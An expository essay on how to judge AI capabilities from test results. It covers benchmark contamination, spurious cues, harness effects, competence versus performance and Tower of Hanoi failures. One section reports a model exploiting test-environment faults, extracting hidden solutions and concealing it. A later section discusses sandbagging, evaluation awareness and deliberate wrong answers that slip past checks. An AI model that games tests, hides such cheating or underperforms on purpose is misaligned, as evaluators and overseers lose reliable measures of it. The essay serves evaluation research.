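Two of the calculation's assumptions often fail in practice. First, the variant may be harder than the original even for a system that has the ability. If such a system passes the variant only half the time, the ratio after a pass drops from 4.5 to 2.5, and a fail is much weaker evidence against the ability. Second, the calculation compares only two explanations, and a third may predict the same results as the ability on both versions.

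Research on infants shows how easily experimenters can overlook a third explanation. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes an example in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines*, based on her 2025 NeurIPS lecture. In an experiment published in 2007, infants watched one puppet push a climber up a hill and another push it down, and nearly all of them then reached for the helper. The experimenters controlled for simpler preferences, such as liking upward movement. But in the helping scenes the climber also bounced at the top, and when a second group varied the bouncing in 2012, the infants' choices depended on the bouncing rather than the helping. The first team objected that the new scenes had obscured the climber's goal. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Controls exclude only the alternative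 explanations that researchers have thought of, so it helps to know which ones to expect.

### Contamination

A language model may pass a test because it has seen the answers, and this is the first explanation to check. *SWE-bench Verified* is a benchmark of 500 programming problems from 12 public software projects. For each problem, the model receives a description of a real fault and the project's code from before the repair, and has to write a fix that passes tests it doesn't see. Companies widely used the benchmark to report progress in programming, and the best score rose from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in the six months before OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark in February 2026.

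OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two faults in the benchmark, the first of which lowers scores. Engineers reviewed the 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent of them. In one problem, the hidden tests call a function named "get_annotation", but the description never mentions that name. A programmer who solved the problem correctly but gave the function another name would fail.

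The second fault, contamination, raises scores, and some of the flawed problems revealed it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible to solve from the information given. One required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the setting had been added around version 4.1 of the software. A system using only programming ability should nearly always fail such problems, while one that remembers the solution should often pass, so each pass is strong evidence of memory.

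To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem, varying its approach over up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced one repair exactly from a fragment of the description. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from another repair word for word, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a problem and its repair from the problem's identification number alone. GPT-5 had the answers, so another model checked the transcripts for hints it might have given, and people reviewed the worst cases.

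The audit establishes that all three models had seen at least some of the problems, but not how much this raised their scores. A model might remember a repair that it could also have worked out. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, on which it had found less contamination, but in a later audit it estimated that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too.

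A simpler check is to compare a system's scores on problems published before and after its training data ended. Mitchell (2023), in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, reports that GPT-4 did much better on one set of programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, than on those published afterwards. OpenAI had searched the training data for test questions by matching strings of text, which misses close copies. Comparing by date doesn't require finding the copies, but it assumes that the later problems are equally hard. Testers can check this by giving both sets to people or to a model with a later cut-off.

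### Retrieval of similar problems, and the dispute over analogies

A new test problem can still closely resemble one in the training data. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati uses the term "approximate retrieval" for cases where a model pieces together an answer from similar problems in its training data without having the general ability. This is harder to rule out than contamination, because searching the training data for copies of the test items won't detect it and writing new items may not prevent it. Testers therefore need to measure how much a problem can differ from familiar examples before the model fails.

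Researchers have disputed whether GPT-3 used analogical reasoning when it passed tests of that ability. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023) gave GPT-3 four sets of analogy problems. It did better than people on three sets and nearly as well on the fourth. One set used strings of letters. For example, if "abc" changes to "abd", then "pqrs" changes to "pqrt", because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet.

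Text on the internet is full of the alphabet in its usual order, so Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell made up new alphabets, with reordered letters or with symbols in place of letters, and showed them to the solver along with the problem. If "t" and "m" change places, the letter after "s" is "m", and the correct answer becomes "pqrm". A solver that relies on the usual order will still answer "pqrt". Mitchell reports that people did about as well with the new alphabets as with the ordinary one, while GPT-3 and the later GPT models they tested did substantially worse. Variants of the other problems, which used grids of digits and short stories, mostly gave the same result.

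Webb and colleagues replied that the altered alphabets test more than analogy, because the solver also has to keep track of positions in an unfamiliar list, and language models of that period were bad at counting. When they used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run its own code, it solved these problems about as well as people did. In terms of the calculation above, they were arguing that the variant was harder even for a system with the ability to reason by analogy.

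The drop is good evidence that the original scores depended partly on familiar material, because people's scores hardly fell when they were given the same unfamiliar alphabet. But it does not show that the models were incapable of analogy, since a system that could only repeat the usual alphabet would have gained little from a counting tool. Newer models have also long since overtaken the ones in dispute, and GPT-4's drop on a made-up alphabet in 2024 is no reason to expect the same from a model released in 2026. Researchers have since applied the same method to other tests, for instance by rewriting stories about false beliefs.

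### Spurious cues

Hans's questioners unwittingly supplied a cue that was correlated with the right answer but unrelated to arithmetic, and datasets can do the same. Mitchell describes a system that identified malignant tumours in skin photographs partly by looking for a ruler, because the malignant tumours in its images were more likely to have one beside them. Another system reached human level on a reasoning test partly because correct answers were more likely to contain certain words, such as "not". In both cases, new items from the same source would have contained the same cues, so the scores would have looked reliable.

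Testers can check whether a system relies on a cue by removing, balancing or reversing it. If they photograph harmless moles with rulers and tumours without them, a system that recognises tumours should do about as well as before, while one that relies on rulers should do worse than chance. Testers can also leave out information that the system would need to use the ability. A model that picks the right answers without seeing the questions must be getting them from the wording of the options.

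These checks are easy to run once someone has noticed the cue. The circus manager who watched von Osten knew a great deal about signalling to horses and still missed the cue, partly because he was looking for the movements trainers normally use. Cues in a large set of text are harder to see, because someone reading a question will usually solve it the intended way and not notice that it could be solved another way.

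### Cheating

A model may have seen a test's answers in training, and an agent with access to files and tools may also find them during the test. In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the length of programming tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same harness, the software that supplies a model's instructions, tools and memory during a test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited faults in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and then tried to hide what it had done.

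METR reports its results as a time horizon. It gives a model more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. The model tends to succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and its 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours, not that the model can work for two hours.

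For GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating. R&D World gives the three estimates:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's normal rule) | about 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Each rule makes a different assumption about what the model would have done if it had not cheated. Counting the runs as failures assumes that it would never have solved those tasks honestly, which is probably too harsh, while counting them as successes assumes that it always would have. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that leaving them out discards data from some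 of the most informative tasks. These included several of the long tasks needed to estimate a long horizon precisely, so the interval is very wide. In any case, 270 hours is far longer than the tasks themselves, which take people a day at most.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication, which is a reason for caution, though the company is unlikely to have pressed for this finding. The figures include only cheating that METR detected. Finding a hidden solution and hiding the evidence takes some skill, so a cheating run demonstrates an ability, as Hans's tapping did, but not the one the task was written to measure. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the same task again, because no scoring rule can show what the model would have done without the loophole.

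### Asking for the rule

Another way to find out how a system reached its answer is to ask it to describe its method. The test must allow different methods to produce the same answer, as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) does. Each ARC problem shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by cutting out whatever is inside the largest rectangle. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In 2024 OpenAI's o3 solved 87.5 per cent of one set of these problems, at an estimated cost of nearly $5,000 per problem, and many people took this as a sign of human-like abstraction.

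Mitchell and her colleagues tested that interpretation with ConceptARC, a simpler set of problems, each about one basic concept, such as inside and outside. They gave the problems to people and to three models: o3 and versions of Claude and Gemini. The models received each grid as rows of numbers, with one number for each colour. Both the people and the models had to produce the new grid and state the rule in words.

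When the models produced a correct grid, they stated the intended rule about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent for people. In the rest of the models' correct answers, the stated rule either did not fit the examples or fitted them without using the intended concept. In one problem about horizontal and vertical shapes, Claude described the rule in those terms, as most people did. The rule o3 gave ignored orientation and did not fit the examples, but happened to produce the right grid. Gemini's rule relied on the size of the numbers that stood for the colours, which people looking at coloured squares could not have used. It fitted the examples but gave the wrong grid.

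At these rates, a model that got 80 per cent of the grids right would have combined a correct grid with the intended rule in only about 56 per cent of its answers. A rule that fits every example is a legitimate solution to the puzzle as set, even if it is unintended, and people sometimes find unintended rules too. Such rules are a problem only when someone concludes from the score that the model uses concepts such as "inside" and will apply them elsewhere.

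Accuracy overstated the models' ability at abstraction when the problems were given as numbers, but understated it when the researchers used pictures instead. With pictures, all three models solved far fewer problems, yet in some cases they stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it, for instance because they misjudged the dimensions of the grid. A preprint of the study appeared in 2025. *Distinguishing performance from competence in evaluations of humanlike abstract reasoning*, a paper by Beger, Yi and colleagues that Mitchell lists as due at NeurIPS 2026, may be the published version.

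This interpretation depends on whether a stated rule reflects the process that produced the grid. The researchers' evidence for this is that the rule almost always matched the model's grid, even when both were wrong. The models were therefore not attaching plausible rules at random. But the rule would also match if a model produced the grid by some other means and then composed a rule to fit it, as people often do when they explain a decision afterwards. Researchers could distinguish these cases by changing the supposed cause, as Pfungst did in his last step. If they replaced the rule in the model's working with a different one and the grid changed to match, that would show that the rule affects the grid. Without that test, the 70 per cent is better evidence of which rules the models can state than of which ones they used.

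### What errors reveal

Errors can be more informative than explanations because a system has no chance to make them look reasonable. Two methods that give the same right answers usually produce different errors. Hans, for example, was sometimes out by one even when the questioner knew the answer. A horse that miscalculated 7 + 6 might be out by any amount, but one that was waiting for the questioner's head to move would tend to stop a tap early or late.

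In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues (2023) looked for a similar pattern in language models. They reasoned that a system trained by autoregression, or next-word prediction, would make more mistakes when the right answer was an unlikely piece of text, even if the task was otherwise identical. One task was to decode a sentence in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Shifting the letters back is equally easy whatever the sentence says, but GPT-4 correctly decoded 51 per cent of the likely sentences and only 13 per cent of the unlikely ones.

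In this control condition, the rival explanation predicted the direction of the difference in advance. The result shows that GPT-4 was not simply applying the procedure. It was not simply guessing likely sentences either, because it got every word of an unlikely sentence right about one time in eight, which a guesser would almost never do. The most natural reading is that it decoded some of the letters and filled in the rest with plausible guesses, much as people do with bad handwriting.

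Later models write out their reasoning before they answer, which should help with letter-by-letter tasks. McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests on o1, the first of OpenAI's models of this type, and found that it did much better overall, especially on rare versions of common tasks. It was still more accurate, and wrote less reasoning, when the answer was likely text than when it was unlikely. Since o1 dates from 2024, these results may not hold for the reasoning models of 2026. They do suggest measuring the length of the reasoning as well as accuracy, because a model can get nearly every answer right and still need more steps for the unlikely ones.

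## If a system fails a test, does it lack the ability?

A system can fail a test because it lacks the ability or because something else prevented it from passing. Some tests in SWE-bench Verified were faulty, and anyone who read them could see the problem. Obstacles are harder to spot when they lie in how the system takes in the task, keeps track of it or gives its answer.

### Competence and performance

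Psychologists call what a system knows its competence, and what it does on a particular occasion its performance. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction to explain why people make mistakes in languages they know. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Someone who speaks only English, however, can't follow a sentence in Mandarin because they don't know the language.

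Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction between performance and competence to programs that label images. Such programs made errors that no person would make, and many researchers concluded that the programs must see in a completely different way from people. Firestone argued that some of these errors came from constraints that people don't share, and he described three ways to make the comparison fairer.

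Researchers can give a program a human limitation. Changes to a picture of a cat that are too small for people to notice can make a program call it a dog. When researchers passed the pictures through a model of the human retina first, the changes needed to fool the program became visibly doglike, and people who saw the picture briefly also took it for a dog.

Researchers can also test people under the same limitation as a machine. One program labelled a meaningless pattern of bars "crossword puzzle", but it had to choose from a fixed list and could not answer "some stripes". People choosing from the same kind of list agreed with the program more often than chance would predict. Above-chance agreement is a fairly weak standard, but it does make the program's error look less strange.

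The third way is to give people and programs test materials suited to each. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply once the patch shrinks below a certain size. The programs' accuracy declined gradually on patches that researchers had chosen to suit people. When researchers chose patches to suit the programs, the programs' accuracy also dropped sharply.

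Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but this might be because their vocal tracts are the wrong shape. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which is much better evidence about chimpanzees' capacity for language than their failure to speak.

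### One failure or many

Because a language model's answers depend partly on chance, a failure may just be bad luck. If a model succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, it fails $n$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with $n$ failures and no successes:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} \quad \text{for large } n$$

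One failure is compatible with a success rate as high as 95 per cent, and ten failures with a rate as high as 26 per cent. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how training changes reasoning, treats a problem as beyond a model's ability after 128 failures, which still allows a success rate of about 2.3 per cent. That rate would not count as a reliable ability, but it could still matter if the action were dangerous, because an agent that tried 1,000 times would succeed about 20 times.

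Repeated attempts also show whether a model has lost an ability or only become less consistent. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical model that attempts each of ten tasks four times.

| | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved every time |
|---|---|---|
| Original conditions | 9 | 9 |
| Harder conditions, ability lost | 6 | 6 |
| Harder conditions, consistency lost | 9 | 0 |

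The models in the last two rows could have the same average score, such as 24 successes in 40 attempts. In the study's actual results, the number of tasks solved at least once was lower for all 13 models under the combined harder conditions. But a few failed attempts are weak evidence that a model can't solve a task. By the formula above, four failures in four attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to 53 per cent.

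### What it means for a model to try

If someone makes no effort on an arithmetic test, their score doesn't show whether they can do arithmetic. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin build this idea into their definition of an ability. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed at it when it tried.

Harding and Sharadin start from a view they think most machine-learning researchers hold, that a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds under some set of conditions, such as a suitable prompt. A model can then fail under bad conditions and still have the ability. But this view is too generous, because it also counts a model that has memorised the answers, or one that is given the instruction "Whatever I ask, output 57" before the question "What is 23 + 34?" Harding and Sharadin therefore require conditions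 under which the model reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task.

They call this "trying", but it does not require the model to want anything. They propose two checks. The output should change when the tester changes something that matters to the task, such as replacing 23 with 24, and stay the same when the tester changes something that doesn't, such as rewording the question to ask for "the sum of" the numbers. The model that always prints 57 fails the first check. The tester discards outputs that fail either check and calculates the success rate from the rest.

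This deals well with refusals. If a model answers every addition problem with "I can't help with that", it isn't trying to add, so its answers aren't evidence that it can't add. Similarly, if a separate filter blocks everything harmful that a model writes, the model can still produce harmful text even though the product as a whole cannot.

The checks work less well for deliberate mistakes. A model might work out each sum correctly and then add one. It would answer 58 to 23 + 34 and 59 to 24 + 34, and rewording the question would make no difference. It would pass both checks, so the tester would count its answers as honest attempts and conclude that it can't add. Harding and Sharadin's full definition can avoid this, because "adds correctly, then adds one" explains the answers better than "tries to add and fails". But the tester has to think of that explanation, which would be much harder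 if the wrong answers followed no pattern. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour will not always show what a model is trying to do, and that testers may need to look inside it.

Discarding answers carries its own risk. Suppose a model says "I don't know" to 95 of 100 sums and gets the other five right. If the tester discards the 95, the model has a perfect score. Harding and Sharadin warn that such a result becomes less reliable as the tester discards more answers, but they set no limit. The tester should at least report both figures, five out of five and five out of 100.

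### Auxiliary demands

An auxiliary demand is anything a task requires other than the ability it is meant to test. For example, putting a sum into a story requires the test-taker to read as well as calculate, whereas using bigger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder. Two sets of experiments from 2023 and 2024 measured how much auxiliary demands lower language models' scores.

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares two ways of testing what a model knows about English. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, the next word should be "are", not "is". A tester can read the probability the model gives each word, or can quote the phrase to the model and ask which of the two words is more likely to come next. Answering the question requires the same knowledge of grammar, but the model must also understand the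 question and report the answer.

Hu and Levy tested six models, the largest of which were versions of GPT-3.5, on predicting words, choosing plausible endings and recognising grammatical sentences. Measuring the probabilities a model assigned to the text nearly always gave better results than asking it a question. The less a question resembled plain word prediction, the less the answers agreed with the probabilities. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a question about grammar does not prove that the model lacks the grammatical knowledge. They suggested treating the probabilities as the model's competence and its answers as its performance.

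The linguist Roni Katzir had argued against any such distinction for language models. People can correct a slip if they have more time, he said, but more time doesn't help a model, so its errors show what it doesn't know. This was reasonable for models that answered at once, but it doesn't fit later ones, which often do better by writing out their reasoning first. Hu and Levy's proposal is also limited. It suits knowledge about which words follow which, but a long proof has no single next word whose probability would show whether the model could find the proof.

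Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether these demands affect weaker models more, as they seem to affect younger children more. They tested 13 models without fine-tuning, from five families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (internal numbers set during training). For each of four abilities, they compared a more demanding test with a less demanding one.

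| Ability | More demanding test | Less demanding test | Did the gap shrink in larger models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Write the missing digits in a grid | Choose from listed answers | Yes (p = 0.009) |
| Reflective reasoning | Write the answer | Choose between the right answer and a tempting wrong one | Not significantly |
| Word prediction | Answer a question about the next word | Read off the word's probability | Yes (p = 0.005) |
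| Grammar | Say which sentence is better | Compare the sentences' probabilities | Yes (p = 0.046) |

For accuracy scores, they measured the gap in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, because percentage gaps tend to shrink as scores approach 100. On this scale, the gap between 40 and 60 per cent (0.81) is nearly equal to the gap between 90 and 95 per cent (0.75).

The problems for reflective reasoning have a wrong answer that seems obvious. For example, if a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, the coat seems to cost $3 but costs $1.50. The larger models strongly preferred the obvious answer even when they only had to choose an answer, not write one. Their failures therefore seem to reflect weak reasoning rather than difficulty writing the answer.

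In the first two comparisons, guessing can produce a gap between the tests even when the model has no hidden ability, because a model without the ability will sometimes pick the right answer from a list but will almost never write it. The grammar comparison avoids this problem because guessing gives 50 per cent on both tests, but its result is only just statistically significant. Word prediction provides the clearest evidence. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten points in its training, and both analogical reasoning and word prediction appeared earlier on the less demanding tests.

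All of these models are small by the standards of 2026. A current leading model would have no trouble saying which of two simple sentences is grammatical, as Hu and Frank's trend suggests. Repeating the comparison on the largest models is difficult because companies often don't let outsiders see the probabilities. For example, OpenAI removed that access for one version of GPT-3.5 two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper.

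Larger models still face other auxiliary demands, such as judging the size of a grid in the picture version of ConceptARC that Mitchell describes in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines*. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that handle both pictures and text, offers a way to measure the effect of such a demand. If $X$ is the task and $A$ the information it depends on, the tester estimates

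$$P(X = 1 \mid do(A = a))$$

which is the model's chance of success when the tester sets that information to a chosen state. The tester can supply nothing, the correct information or false information. If a model completes far more grids once someone tells it their size, then misjudging the size was causing many of its failures. This works only for obstacles that the tester has thought of, and the tester must make sure that the added information doesn't give away the answer.

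### Misunderstood instructions

Participants in psychology experiments usually practise first so that the experimenter can check whether they understand the task. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (Hu and Lewis, 2024) shows what can go wrong when nobody checks this for a language model, using the *n*-back task, a common test of working memory. The participant sees a series of letters and has to say whether each one matches the letter *n* places earlier. In the series K, A, K, R, the second K is a match in the 2-back task but not in the 1-back task. The participant must remember the last *n* letters and update them with each new one.

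Earlier researchers had found that GPT-3.5 did well on the 1-back task but much worse on the 2-back and 3-back tasks. They concluded that its working memory could hold about three items, much like a person's. Hu and Lewis repeated the test with GPT-3.5 and seven other models. Each model saw the instructions and a worked example, followed by 24 letters, eight of which were matches. It had to name the letter it was comparing with the current one, so a wrong answer showed which letter it had used instead.

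| Model | Correct letter, 1-back | Correct letter, 2-back | Correct letter, 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 100% | 9% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 51% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 57% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 99% | 93% |

When Qwen failed the 2-back task, it nearly always named the letter one place back, so it was doing the 1-back task almost perfectly. In a further test, it practised on short sequences and was told whether each answer was right, yet it never got two in a row right in ten tries. A person who did this would seem to have misunderstood the instructions, so an experimenter would not record it as a memory limit.

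Gemma scored about as well as GPT-3.5 but behaved differently, starting with the 2-back task and drifting into the 1-back task about halfway through. When Hu and Lewis put 1-back errors into its earlier answers, it was more likely to keep making them. This could be called a memory failure, since keeping hold of the instructions is arguably part of working memory, but it is not the three-letter limit that was originally claimed.

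Llama continued up to the 10-back task, where it named the correct letter 57 per cent of the time, or 72 per cent after seeing examples of all the easier versions. Its match-or-no-match answers were 72 and 85 per cent correct, respectively, but a model that always answered "different" would be right for 16 of the 24 letters, or 67 per cent. The letters that the models named are therefore much more informative.

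### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published a widely reported argument from failure, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested models that write out their reasoning, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on puzzles whose difficulty could be raised step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $N$ discs takes $2^N - 1$ moves, and the models had to list every move.

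The reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both kinds got almost no harder puzzles right. For the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at roughly eight to ten discs. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them the solution procedure hardly helped. The researchers took these results as evidence of fundamental limits in the models' reasoning.

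The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which Alex Lawsen posted with a Claude model as co-author. Lawsen meant it partly as a joke and later acknowledged mistakes in it, but each of its main objections deserves a separate answer.

One objection was that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so it was wrong to count those cases as failures. But the objection doesn't explain why Claude also failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

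Another proposed explanation was that the answers were too long for the models' output limits. This could explain failures only on the largest towers. At about ten tokens (words or word fragments) per move, 12 discs take about 41,000 tokens and 13 take about 82,000, while the limit was 64,000. Ten discs take only about 10,000, and the models were already failing there. In a follow-up, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues let models give their moves a few at a time, but the models still had trouble at around eight discs. The same researchers found that models could solve river-crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs when tested only on solvable versions.

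Lawsen also reported that models could write a short program that solved the Tower of Hanoi for 15 discs. The models could therefore state the procedure, possibly from memory, since the puzzle is a standard programming exercise. But the Apple researchers had tested whether models could carry out the procedure themselves, which writing a program doesn't show.

The scoring also matters, because one wrong move makes the whole answer count as wrong. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time, independently of the others.

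| Discs | Moves | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

A constant, very small error rate therefore produces something like a collapse, although the observed collapse was steeper. Some models may also have stopped listing moves because the list was so long, in which case Harding and Sharadin would not count their answers as attempts.

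Few people could write out 1,023 moves without a mistake either, and the Apple researchers did not test any people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. The Apple results support the narrower claim that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure in writing, even when given the instructions. They don't show that those models could not reason, and they provide little evidence about the models of late 2026.

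### Two scores on the same day

Recent results show how far a score can depend on the harness. ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the grid puzzles described earlier, puts an agent into small games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of them. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was about 0.5 per cent. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra had scored 62.7 per cent on its standard harness and 99.9 per cent on a second harness on the same day. The second harness used features OpenAI designed to manage the text the model has in front of it as it works.

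Which of these scores measures Astra's ability depends partly on what counts as part of Astra. Harding and Sharadin treat whatever stays the same in every test as part of the model, and whatever varies as a condition of testing. The harness varied here, so it was a condition. On their definition, a model has an ability if it succeeds under one suitable set of conditions. By that standard, the higher score is the better guide to whether the model can work out an unfamiliar game, and nearly all the points it lost on the standard harness were lost for reasons other than lacking that ability.

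This assumes that the second harness did not supply the solutions. A harness with stored solutions could give almost any model a perfect score. A tester could check by putting a weaker OpenAI model into the same harness. If that model also scored close to 100 per cent, most of the result would be due to the harness. The conclusion also depends on how the tester defines the ability. Managing a long record of past moves is an auxiliary demand if the aim is to test how well a model works out rules, but it is part of the ability if the aim is to test whether the model can play alone for hours.

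The ARC Prize Foundation uses the standard score to compare models from different companies, which makes sense because all the models get the same harness. But the same harness can still prevent a model from showing its ability, as happened with the image patches chosen to suit people. Without the second harness, people would have had good reason to think that Astra lacked the ability to solve more than a third of the benchmark. Another model with a low score may also do better with a better harness.

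### Deliberate underperformance and evaluation awareness

Everything so far assumes that the system isn't trying to fail. People sometimes do badly on purpose, for example to avoid an unpleasant job, and language models can too if their instructions or training give them a reason. Testers call this sandbagging. A model might give wrong answers about chemistry if it has read that a high score will prevent its release.

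A model is more likely to fail on purpose in tests, while performing normally elsewhere, if it can tell when someone is testing it. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, and OpenAI looked for signs of this awareness in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). During one OpenAI training run, the share of test cases in which the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent. The figure leaves out any awareness that the model did not write down, and some of the rise could come from a change in how it wrote its reasoning. A model that notices a test might also just as well work harder as fail on purpose.

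Even occasional underperformance makes a failure much weaker evidence. In the earlier calculation, a fail on the variant of the analogy item left an 11 per cent chance that the system had the ability. Now suppose that a system with the ability also fails on purpose one time in five. Its failure rate rises from 10 per cent to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28 per cent, while the rate for a system using a shortcut stays at 80 per cent. The chance that the system has the ability after a fail becomes

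$$\frac{0.28}{0.28 + 0.80} \approx 26\%$$

If a model decided at the start to fail the whole test, adding questions would not reveal whether it has the ability. A pass is much less affected by this problem, since a system that lacks the ability would need some shortcut or outside help to pass.

Testers can look for underperformance by changing the model's reasons to fail. They might give it the same questions twice, telling it once that high scores will delay its release and once that low scores will. A large difference between the scores would show that at least the lower one was not the model's best. Two equally low scores would be harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored both notices or recognised them as part of a test. Testers can also fine-tune the model on a few correct answers. If its score then rises sharply on quite different questions, it probably had most of the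 ability already, though it could have learned some from those answers.

### When a failure should count

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two human-centred biases that lead people to underestimate language models. The first, auxiliary oversight, is overlooking other factors that can make a model fail even though it has the competence, as in the original reading of GPT-3.5's *n*-back scores. The second, mechanistic chauvinism, is denying that a model has an ability because it works differently from people. For example, it would be a mistake to dismiss a model's correct sums because it didn't carry digits as schoolchildren do, if its method also worked for new sums.

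Millière and Rathkopf recommend looking inside models to check whether auxiliary factors caused a failure. They are more cautious about using the same methods against mechanistic chauvinism, because a familiar-looking pattern in a model can have little to do with how the model works. They also accept that passing a test can be as misleading as failing one.

The argument that a system can fail a test and still have the ability could, if taken too far, excuse any failure. A model's defenders can blame the prompt, then the harness, then a lack of effort, and there will always be another prompt to try. If no failure could count against the claim that a model has an ability, the claim would not help anyone predict what the model will do.

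An excuse for a failure has to lead to a prediction that testers can check, as Pfungst checked von Osten's excuse for Hans by using blinders. If output length caused a failure, the model should succeed when it can answer in short pieces, but this did not happen for the Tower of Hanoi. Firestone describes nine image-recognition networks that researchers trained on simple drawings. The networks learned to tell whether one shape was touching or inside another, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. Poor vision could not explain this, and neither could the answer format, since the networks had the same two possible answers as people. Firestone concluded that these networks really lacked something that people have, though the result applies only to networks of that type.

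## Do tests made for people and animals measure the same thing in machines?

Psychologists have tried out their tests of memory and reasoning on large numbers of people, so it is tempting to give a language model the same test and interpret its score in the same way. This is legitimate only if the test has measurement invariance between people and models. If $X$ is the score, $\theta$ the level of the ability and $g$ the population, this means that

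$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \theta, g] = \mathbb{E}[X \mid \theta] \quad \text{for every } \theta \text{ and } g$$

If a test measures the same ability in people and models, a person and a model with equal ability should have the same expected score. People and models can still get very different scores, as long as the difference comes from the ability.

### Digit span

Digit-span tests are a standard measure of short-term memory. The tester reads out a list of digits, about one a second, and the person repeats it. The lists get longer until the person makes mistakes, and most adults manage about seven digits. They have to remember the digits because they can't hear them again. But if a tester types the list into a language model's prompt, the digits are still there when the model answers, so it can copy them.

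Suppose the test has ten lists, one of each length from 4 to 13 digits, and the score is the number of lists repeated correctly. A person who can hold $\theta$ digits in memory will, roughly, repeat every list up to that length and fail the longer ones, so their expected score is $\theta - 3$. A model that copies each list correctly 98 per cent of the time has an expected score of 9.8, regardless of how many digits it could retain after they were removed from its prompt.

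| Digits the test-taker can retain | Expected score of a person | Expected score of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 9.8 |
| 7 | 4 | 9.8 |
| 12 | 9 | 9.8 |

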